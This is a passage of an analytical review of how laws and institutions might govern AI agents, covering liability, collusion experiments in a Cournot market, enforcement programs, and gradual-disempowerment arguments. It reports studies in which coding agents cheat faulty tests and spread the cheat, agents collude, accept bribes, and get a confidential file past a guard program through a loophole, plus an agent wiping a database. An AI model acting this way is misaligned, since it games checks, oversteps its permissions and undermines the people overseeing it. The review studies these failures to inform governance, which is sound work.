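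Brensing favours caution because nobody can currently tell whether an AI system is conscious. Treating an unconscious system as though it mattered wastes money and complicates the law, while exploiting a conscious one could be a grave and irreversible wrong. This is a good reason to avoid needless cruelty and to study the question, but a weaker reason to adopt Brensing's own scheme. The holding company can still shut down the AI system, which owns nothing itself, so a conscious system would gain little protection from running a company. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant responded to the uncertainty differently, arguing that nobody has to build AI systems that could be moral patients and that society could restrict or ban attempts to do so.

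People may also have reasons to protect an AI system that have nothing to do with its feelings. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades consulting an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Deleting it might wrong the family even if the system felt nothing. However, they warn that companies can profit from making their products seem lovable and vulnerable. They recommend that policy aim to reduce conflict between people rather than protect the supposed feelings of software.

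The two sides disagree about whether duties without rights make sense. Salib and Goldstein argue that imposing legal duties on an AI system without rights is largely pointless, because penalties can't deter a system with nothing to lose. Formosa and colleagues argue that an unconscious moral agent could fairly have duties without rights, since there would be nobody to treat unfairly. LawAI's proposal to give AI agents legal duties suggests how such duties could work without threatening the agent with a penalty. If the cold-store agent had a legal duty to take care of the fish, its developer could train it to check the room number before switching anything off. If it failed to check, the merchant could hold the company that used it liable for the breach and recover the full $100,000.

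## Can rules and institutions govern large groups of AI agents?

Liability, registration and legal personhood mostly deal with one AI agent and the people behind it. But agents increasingly work in groups, where they build on one another's output or compete in the same market. A group can misbehave even if each member would have behaved well alone.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

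Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The cheat may have shown them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. If so, removing rejected work from the record would be safer than labelling it. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but it stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents gave warnings.

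Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Good training may therefore protect a group, but a firm that tests its agents only one at a time cannot tell whether its model would resist in the same way.

Agents that share a model tend to share its errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence, as Törnberg points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026). If a model misreads a certain kind of invoice, ten copies of it may be no better at checking that invoice than one. Groups can also develop their own conventions, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents that seem well behaved in separate tests can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly, because each is good at pursuing the goal it was given.

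### Traffic laws for robots

Computer scientists were already writing rules for groups of agents in the early 1990s. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a building with a hundred or so robots, each programmed by a different person. They proposed a "social law" such as keeping to the right, which prevents head-on collisions and leaves the rest to the individual programmers. This was a compromise between central planning and negotiation. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but might have to start again whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might then be negotiating at every step.

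A law that prevents collisions between robots can still be inefficient. One such law made every robot follow a single winding path through the whole building, so a robot might have to go almost all the way round to reach the next square. A second law, for robots that could sense others nearby, used one-way streets and priority rules to allow much more direct routes.

Both laws worked only if every programmer obeyed them. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* soon objected that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeyed. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a warehouse where robots keep to the traffic laws and put tools back after use, until a new designer brings in a robot that ignores the laws to get more done. It proposes programming the other robots so that breaking the laws is no longer an advantage. Tennenholtz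 (1998) conceded that the theory had neglected whether laws would remain stable when agents had different designers. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still treats the assumption of obedience as a problem to solve.

Later researchers borrowed more from human institutions. They built "electronic institutions", software that sets out roles, permitted messages and sanctions but leaves each agent's inner workings to its designer. Boer and Sileno have since revised their chapter *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) to cover today's AI agents, and they find surprisingly little of this work in current systems.

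### A market with two sellers

The Institutional AI project is an attempt to revive it. In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforced rules in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

Their market had two firms and two products, A and B. The price of each product was 100 minus half the number of units of that product on sale. Suppose Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

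The firms can do better by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, while customers pay more and get less. Either firm could earn another 200 in a round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, but this would cost the rival 600, and the rival could do the same in the next round. Two firms that expect to keep meeting may therefore leave each other's product alone without ever agreeing to.

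An AI agent ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see past prices and quantities and keep notes, but could not send each other messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules.** The agents received only the description of the market and their goal.
- **Rules in the prompt.** The agents also received a written "constitution" that banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. Nobody enforced it.
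- **Rules enforced through a governance graph.** A governance graph is a public diagram of the statuses a firm can have, such as "warned", "fined" and "suspended", and of what moves it from one to another.

In the last condition, an ordinary program, with no language model in it, checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as heavy specialisation or parallel changes. Another program imposed the penalties and kept a permanent log. Fines started at 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 100 per cent, and a suspended firm had to stop producing for several rounds. Firms could also earn back good standing. Before each round, both agents received a notice of each firm's status and advice on how to recover.

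These penalties work as a price, like the marketplace's fines on the phone seller. In the example above, dividing the market brings in an extra 356 a round. A 35 per cent fine on 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm if the chance of having to pay is at least 56 per cent. At the top rate, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the six pairs, three used the same model for both agents and three used different models. Each pair played 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The collusion score ran from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) and depended on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. A complete division of the market scores 4.

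| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Rules in the prompt | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The governance graph reduced the average score for all six pairs. The written rules had inconsistent effects, lowering the score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement did not eliminate collusion, and the threat of enforcement was seldom enough to prevent it, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

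### What a simulation with known rules can show

A competition authority investigating a real market has to estimate the firms' costs and guess what the firms would have done otherwise. In a simulation, researchers know the costs, can calculate the competitive outcome, and can run the same models again under different rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the governance graph as a whole changed how these agents behaved.

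The study gives weaker evidence about which part of the graph caused the effect. The notices threatened fines, but they also included a statement that the firm was under review and advice to spread its production across both products. Some agents may have been following the advice. A condition with the notices but no fines would help to separate the effects of the advice and the fines. The fines also targeted much the same features of the market that the researchers used to score collusion. The researchers had tuned the penalties in pilot runs, although they collected the reported results afterwards with the settings fixed.

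Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably restrain agents under pressure to make a profit. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026) suggests that this depends on the rule and on what the agent gives up by obeying it. In the study, a planning agent handled a confidential file that it could send to an outside specialist only with approval. When given no rule, the agent sent the file without approval in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed rule reduced it to zero.

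The detailed rule specified the forbidden act exactly, and the agent could earn 9 points by getting approval, compared with 10 by the forbidden route. In the Cournot market, an agent had to work out how much specialisation counted as dividing the market, and competing would have cost it about a fifth of its profit. The models also differed, and only one agent made decisions in Abdullah X's task, so the comparison is loose. Still, the Cournot result is not a good reason to give up on written rules.

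### Seven principles and a journal

Törnberg's proposal focuses more on how groups of agents can do useful work without drifting from human purposes than on markets. It draws on research into how communities manage shared resources and how scientists correct one another's mistakes. The main example is a scientific journal in which AI agents write, review and edit the papers. The table lists Törnberg's seven principles, each with a rule that might put it into practice and a way it could fail.

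| Principle | Possible rule for the journal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions | Agents write superficial reviews or trade favours |
| Those in authority answer for their decisions | Good reviewers become editors, and authors can appeal | Established editors gather power and reward conformity |
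| Separate jobs stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves | The two groups fail to coordinate |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Different models still share errors |
| Members can criticise and correct results | Agents earn rewards for repeating studies and finding faults | Pointless challenges flood the journal |
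| People set the direction | People choose the goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easy to measure |
| The institution learns | People compare rules and revise them | Rules that work separately clash when combined |

Törnberg has built such a journal, MoltJournal, which uses five of the principles. Its rules are machine-readable, and a public log records what agents do. The operator remains responsible for an agent and keeps the same identity even when the agent's model changes. This prevents an agent from escaping a bad reputation by taking a new name, at least if operators cannot easily do the same. Törnberg designed and runs the journal and presents it as an illustration, so it is not yet evidence that the principles work.

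To get such evidence, Törnberg proposes experiments on matched populations, in which two groups of agents have the same models, tasks and computing power but different rules. One group might review papers voluntarily, while agents in the other had to review before they could publish. The researchers could plant papers with known errors and count how many each group caught. They would separately check whether each group kept to its authorised goals, since a group could get better at science while getting worse at staying within its limits. Nobody can do this with human societies, which always differ in more than their rules. But the results may change with the next model, as the behaviour of single agents does.

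### Sixteen institutions

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Each of these functions has four parts, which gives sixteen institutions, including production, legislation, courts and education.

Ruan checked this list against OpenClaw (the software that ran the agent MJ Rathbun) and the services around it, including the social network Moltbook. The check used 64 yes-or-no questions, four for each institution, and at most 19 per cent of the answers (about 12) were yes. The agents had plenty of technical infrastructure, such as a registry where they could find new skills, but almost no active government. Ruan found no coordination between the institutions that did exist, and nothing that grounded them in shared values.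 Services that other developers had built for agents, such as payment systems and communication standards, showed much the same pattern.

The list may help designers notice what they have forgotten, but they can't tell from a low score what to build first. A chess club usually manages without its own legislature or courts, partly because it can rely on its country's. The people who run OpenClaw agents live under such institutions too. To show that a missing institution matters, researchers would need to add it to one group of agents but not another, and see whether the first group had better outcomes, such as less fraud. Ruan accepts that the scheme describes what a society of agents should have and does not predict that agents will obey it.

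### Agents that give and demand accounts

Most proposals hold people accountable for what agents do. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what software agents would need to take part in accountability themselves, by explaining their conduct and asking others to explain theirs. They draw on scholars of public accountability, who describe a stage of questioning between the explanation and the judgement.

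Suppose a shop's AI agent asks a warehouse's agent why an order left two days late. The warehouse agent replies that its stock list showed the goods as missing, and after another question the shop's agent learns that a supplier had stopped updating the list. Sending the goods by express delivery and checking the supplier's updates every morning would help much more than fining the warehouse. Cranefield and Oren stress that accountability can lead to redress, compensation or a change of procedure as well as punishment, and that it helps a system to learn. This makes it suitable for agents that do not fear sanctions.

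They also expect the prospect of penalties to make agents perform well, which works only if an agent has something to lose. More immediately, the warehouse agent's explanation may be no more reliable than the apology from the agent that wiped a company's database. The shop's agent would need access to the warehouse's records to check it, and the warehouse may not want to share them.

### Who enforces the rules?

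Unlike the program that enforced the rules in the Cournot market, agents that enforce rules can sometimes be bribed. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents received 10 points a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. In one version, every point in the pot returned half a point to each of the five, so an agent lost half a point for each point it contributed, while the group as a whole gained 1.5. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and in some games the others could also pay the leader.

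GPT-5.6 Luna leaders gave smaller fines to members who offered money. When leaders had only their own earnings to consider, they fined members who had contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if the member had offered a payment. Among leaders instructed to put the group's earnings first, the average fines were 2.3 points without an offer and 0.7 with one. Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered payments, and their leaders did not reduce fines for those who did. However, some of these leaders fined so heavily that the fines themselves reduced the group's earnings.

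Publishing the payments and fines often made matters worse. Baltaji and Varshney planted a member who never contributed but offered the leader one point every round. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this reduced the group's earnings by 15 to 19 per cent when the history was private and by 20 to 26 per cent when everyone could see it. One likely reason is that members could see the planted agent going unpunished. They could not remove the leader, so they could only use the information to copy the planted agent.

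Agents may also respond to punishment differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), simulated groups played a similar game in which members could pay to punish one another. This option had raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered the agents' contributions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues found that some older models cooperated well while rarely punishing anyone, whereas OpenAI's o1-mini mostly contributed little or nothing. Those models are now obsolete, but the results are a reason to test a sanction on agents before relying on it.

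Törnberg's journal would face the same risks if agents served as editors. An author could bribe an editor with a favourable review instead of money, and a public log would not help unless someone outside the deal could overturn the editor's decision. Appeals are meant to allow this, but another copy of the editor's model may well repeat the original mistake if it hears the appeal.

### Who sets the rules?

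In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) instead let five agents that shared a fishery propose laws and vote on them. The agents could fine members for catching too much, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down.

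This is hard to call simply a failure, since many people would also refuse to vote a neighbour out to starve. But someone has to decide how such a conflict should end, and agents' votes are a poor way to decide it if the fish belong to a town. An experiment can measure whether agents keep to a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over an AI institution's goals and the risks it may take, and wants those people to answer to everyone affected.

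At present, platform owners often have the authority to govern AI agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) holds that agents form a society only when they share rules and face consequences for breaking them, and it expects the system or platform that hosts them to impose both. It compares this to the social contract, in which members accept common constraints in order to live together. The comparison somewhat overstates how far those affected have consented. An agent does not choose its platform, its operator may have accepted the rules by clicking a button, and the people it deals with may not have accepted them at all.

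Boer and Sileno's practical test for any automated institution is whether a complaint about a decision can reach a party with the power to revise it. They also warn against letting the same party direct an institution and interpret its rules, because it can then read the rules to suit its own aims. The governance graph makes a firm's status public and lets the firm recover by changing its behaviour, but neither feature lets it argue that it did nothing wrong. A firm might specialise because it is much better at making one product, and it would need someone to hear that argument.

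### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Agents can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose the two firms in the Cournot market stop dividing it, and each makes 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. Market shares are then almost the same as under competition, so the collusion score is 0. But the firms still sell only 60 units of each product, so customers still pay 70, and each firm earns 1,580 instead of the 1,444 it would earn under competition. None of the program's four warning signs measures total output. Agents that don't talk to each other would find this arrangement harder to reach than one product each, and nothing suggests that they did reach it. But the published results include market shares and profits, not prices, so they do not show how much customers gained when the collusion score fell.

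Abdullah X found agents using a loophole in practice. One version of the file experiment used a guard program that blocked forbidden transfers by checking the file's current status. Some ordinary changes to the file altered its status but not what its owner allowed. In the 96 runs designed to test this weakness, the agent got the file past the guard 22 times, although nobody had told it to look for a way round. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did this 18 times, and two of the four models never did. A better guard checked the owner's original permission and let no forbidden transfers through. It still had to block forbidden attempts in 51 of all 384 runs, whereas agents given the detailed written rule made none.

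The better guard worked because its designer had thought of the loophole in advance. Courts exist partly for the cases that nobody thought of, and Boer and Sileno argue that this is why software cannot fully replace judgement after the event. A customer who still paid 70 after the firms had stopped dividing the market would have good reason to complain. The monitoring program would detect nothing wrong with the firms' market shares, so the customer would have to complain to someone who could look at the price and change what the program measures.

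## Can institutions constrain AI if they run on it?

The customer's complaint about prices is useful only if someone can still overrule the monitoring program. Overruling it may get harder as competition authorities, courts and tax offices start to use AI themselves. Liability, registers and rules for groups of agents all depend on institutions that can act independently of the systems they constrain, and several writers doubt that institutions will be able to.

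### Artificial agents before computers

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) describes states and corporations as powerful artificial agents that people already live with and only partly control. Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called the state an "Artificiall Man" and compared it to machines such as watches. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes did not think the state was any cleverer than its members. Its strength is that it can act on a scale no individual can match, and it is supposed to work even when a fool is in charge. States and companies have helped people live longer and become richer, but they have also brought world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

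Societies have developed ways to restrain states and companies, such as elections and courts. According to TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series Hosts David Runciman* (2024), the notice for one of his talks, such checks and balances must now be made relevant to AI. But Runciman worries that states, companies and AI systems could cooperate in ways that leave people out. Until now, states and companies have needed people to do their work, but AI might remove that need.

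### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into an argument in which no AI system has to rebel:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
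3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, companies can use their wealth to shape the laws that are supposed to restrain them.
6. People could eventually be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure what they need to survive.

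Suppose a government orders its tax office to investigate everyone who gives money to the opposition. Human inspectors can object, resign or call a journalist. But if the office has replaced nine in ten inspectors with AI agents because the agents find more tax evasion at lower cost, the government needs only a few willing managers to give the agents new instructions. The agents might refuse if their developer had trained them to, but the government could then look for another supplier.

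AI could also change where a government's income comes from. A government that taxes wages needs people to be healthy, educated and in work. Suppose AI takes over so many jobs that wage taxes fall from half of all revenue to a tenth, and a few companies that own data centres pay most of the rest. The government then has more reason to please those companies and less reason to please everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Governments have also traditionally needed police officers and soldiers who are willing to act against protesters, and automated forces would remove that limit too. A taxpayer could still go to court, but judges who relied on AI to understand the tax code might struggle to question what the tax office's AI had done.

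The argument depends on how much institutions respond to people because they need them. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet politicians are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Both examples suggest that votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need. Defenders of the argument could reply that pensioners vote in a system that other people's work sustains, and that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Every country so far has needed many people's labour, so we cannot tell from history whether votes would be enough to protect people in a country that needed almost nobody's.

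*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for missing mechanisms and for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The tax office illustrates the problem, because voters could stop the replacement of inspectors at any stage, and an office that keeps its inspectors will not lose customers to a rival. Competition explains much better why companies and armies would replace their staff, since a cheaper rival could ruin a company. The scenario therefore seems more plausible for companies and armies than for tax offices, although a government short of money may cut inspectors even without a rival.

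### The power of go-betweens

An institution can also lose influence while keeping all its staff, if people increasingly deal with one another through software that somebody else runs. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) calls such software, which includes search engines, online marketplaces, social networks and AI assistants, an algorithmic intermediary. Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. An intermediary gives its owner power over its users, changes the power users have over one another, and gradually reshapes wider structures such as markets and public debate.

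A law usually forbids an act and punishes those who do it anyway, whereas an intermediary can make the act impossible. In Meta's virtual world, for instance, the software keeps avatars apart so they cannot grope each other. Few people would object to that, but a tax office could use the same technique to build a filing system with no way to enter a disputed deduction, which a taxpayer could at least write in the margin of a paper form.

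Lazar holds that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its makers and deployers could not foresee and control. His example is a language model that decides how to apply its developer's vague and sometimes conflicting principles to each request. He adds that this does not make the model morally responsible.

This account is less gloomy than that of Kulveit and colleagues. An intermediary has an owner who can change it for billions of people at once, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he altered Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. Critics therefore know whom to press for change, which is harder with a language or a market because nobody controls it. Lazar concludes that algorithmic power can be acceptable if those who use it have the authority to do so, follow legitimate procedures and pursue justified ends. However,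 the owner has only partial control when the system makes decisions the owner could not foresee.

### Can AI outrun the law?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that neither democracies nor dictatorships can hold increasingly autonomous AI to account. Veitch borrows the term "a-legal" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for acts that the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. Judges can decide whether a company broke copyright law by copying songs from the internet to train a model. But Veitch thinks they cannot rule on the legality of what an autonomous agent later decides, because the agent is not a legal person and no penalty can motivate it.

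Veitch describes how companies first use the law to protect risky and profitable investments in AI, a practice he calls "venture legalism". Their products then spread through society and government until withdrawing them becomes very difficult, and some of what the products do escapes legal control. Governments also buy from these companies, and may not want the public to know how their surveillance systems work. A dictatorship has the further problem that it cannot frighten an AI agent or count on its loyalty.

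The horse is an awkward example for Veitch, because the law has dealt with horses for centuries by giving duties to their owners. Courts have treated AI similarly. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, although nobody could punish the chatbot. Veitch's argument is more convincing for agents that control their own money and run on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers. Such an agent may have no owner to sue, and the computers it runs on may belong to thousands of people in different countries.

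He also argues that people overestimate how well the law restrained power in the past. Until the early 1990s, for example, English law allowed a man to rape his wife with impunity. Veitch expects the reply that Parliament and the courts can change bad laws, and answers that restraining AI would mean giving up foundations of capitalist law, such as property and individual legal personality. That seems exaggerated. The EU's revised product liability rules rely on ordinary ideas about companies and property, yet they make manufacturers pay for some unexpected behaviour by their software. A more plausible worry is that governments will hesitate to enforce such rules against a company whose systems they cannot do without.

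### Algorithms supervising algorithms

Even a government willing to constrain AI may act too slowly. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) observes that AI agents make decisions much faster than people can review them. The usual proposals, automated monitoring and digital systems to identify and license agents, use more algorithms to control the existing ones, and each addition leaves less room for human decisions. Almeida and colleagues want people to define and record what each agent is for, so that responsibility can be traced to someone, and to lead the audits.

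Human auditors can check an AI system's work by sampling it, so they don't have to match its speed. Suppose the tax office's AI agents assess a million returns a year, and inspectors recheck a random thousand. If 2 per cent of the assessments are wrong, the inspectors should find about 20 errors, enough to show that the overall rate is probably between 1 and 3 per cent. But they can do this only if they still know how to assess a return without AI. Random checks are also likely to miss rare, serious errors. If the agents wrongly accuse 50 taxpayers of fraud, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the sample includes any of them. Those taxpayers need an official who will read their complaints and can reverse the decisions.

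### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep improving, but expect its effects on society to take decades, because organisations have to develop useful applications and then rearrange their work around them. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much more once owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

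"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, which found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. A tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

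Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They prefer audits, monitoring, tight limits on access, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They also think that companies have commercial reasons to keep control. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo did better than Cruise, which fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

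A slow transition would give governments time to respond, but it would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. The prediction about human work is a better reply, because if tax offices cannot function without skilled human supervisors, those supervisors can still refuse an improper order. But AI may also learn to do much of the supervising, so they may not remain indispensable. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay does not address the worry about soldiers who cannot refuse orders.

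### AI as a separate centre of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes constraining AI by treating some systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. A system counts as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. The paper does not claim that these systems have minds. People can limit such a system by refusing to use it, the state by banning it or requiring a way to switch it off, and businesses by restricting its training data and abilities.

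Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI has only the authority that people and institutions lend it, and that it cannot win back their trust by explaining itself or promising to reform. In one of their examples, a British government system flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no good way to object, because the staff they dealt with also relied on the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest independent boards that can withdraw a system's authorisation, and automatic end dates for systems that governments introduce in an emergency.

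These are sensible measures, but they do not depend on the idea of a fourth power. Under a separation of powers, a court can check a government because its judges do not work for the government. An AI system usually belongs to a business and may work for the state, so it is hardly separate from either. Describing it as a separate power could also encourage "agency washing" by the company that profits from it. And if the tax office, its auditor and the court all use the same model, they are less independent of one another than they appear under the constitution.

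### What the figures show

Surveys from 2026 support the prediction of slow adoption, at least in business. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures, although more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

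None of these figures measures dependence on AI, which matters more to the argument about disempowerment. A company where everyone uses AI to polish emails could stop using it tomorrow, while a tax office with one AI system that nobody understands might be unable to. The surveys also cover businesses and employees in general, so they are weak evidence about governments. The table lists observations that would help decide between the two views for the tax office.

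| What to observe | Favours gradual disempowerment | Favours normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| A week without the AI system | Assessments stop | Inspectors continue, more slowly |
| Errors planted in the AI's work | Staff approve most of them | Staff find and correct most of them |
| An improper order from a minister | Nobody is in a position to refuse | Staff can refuse, and the order becomes public |
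| A fall in revenue from wages | Spending follows the wishes of the largest taxpayers | Spending still follows the wishes of voters |
| A dispute with the AI supplier | The government gives way | The government changes supplier |

Britain has had something like the first of these tests. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government used an algorithm to decide pupils' A-level grades, which universities use to choose students. The algorithm marked down many pupils from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry ministers abandoned it and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do that because the teachers were still there and knew their pupils, whereas a tax office that had dismissed its inspectors ten years earlier would have nobody to make the assessments.
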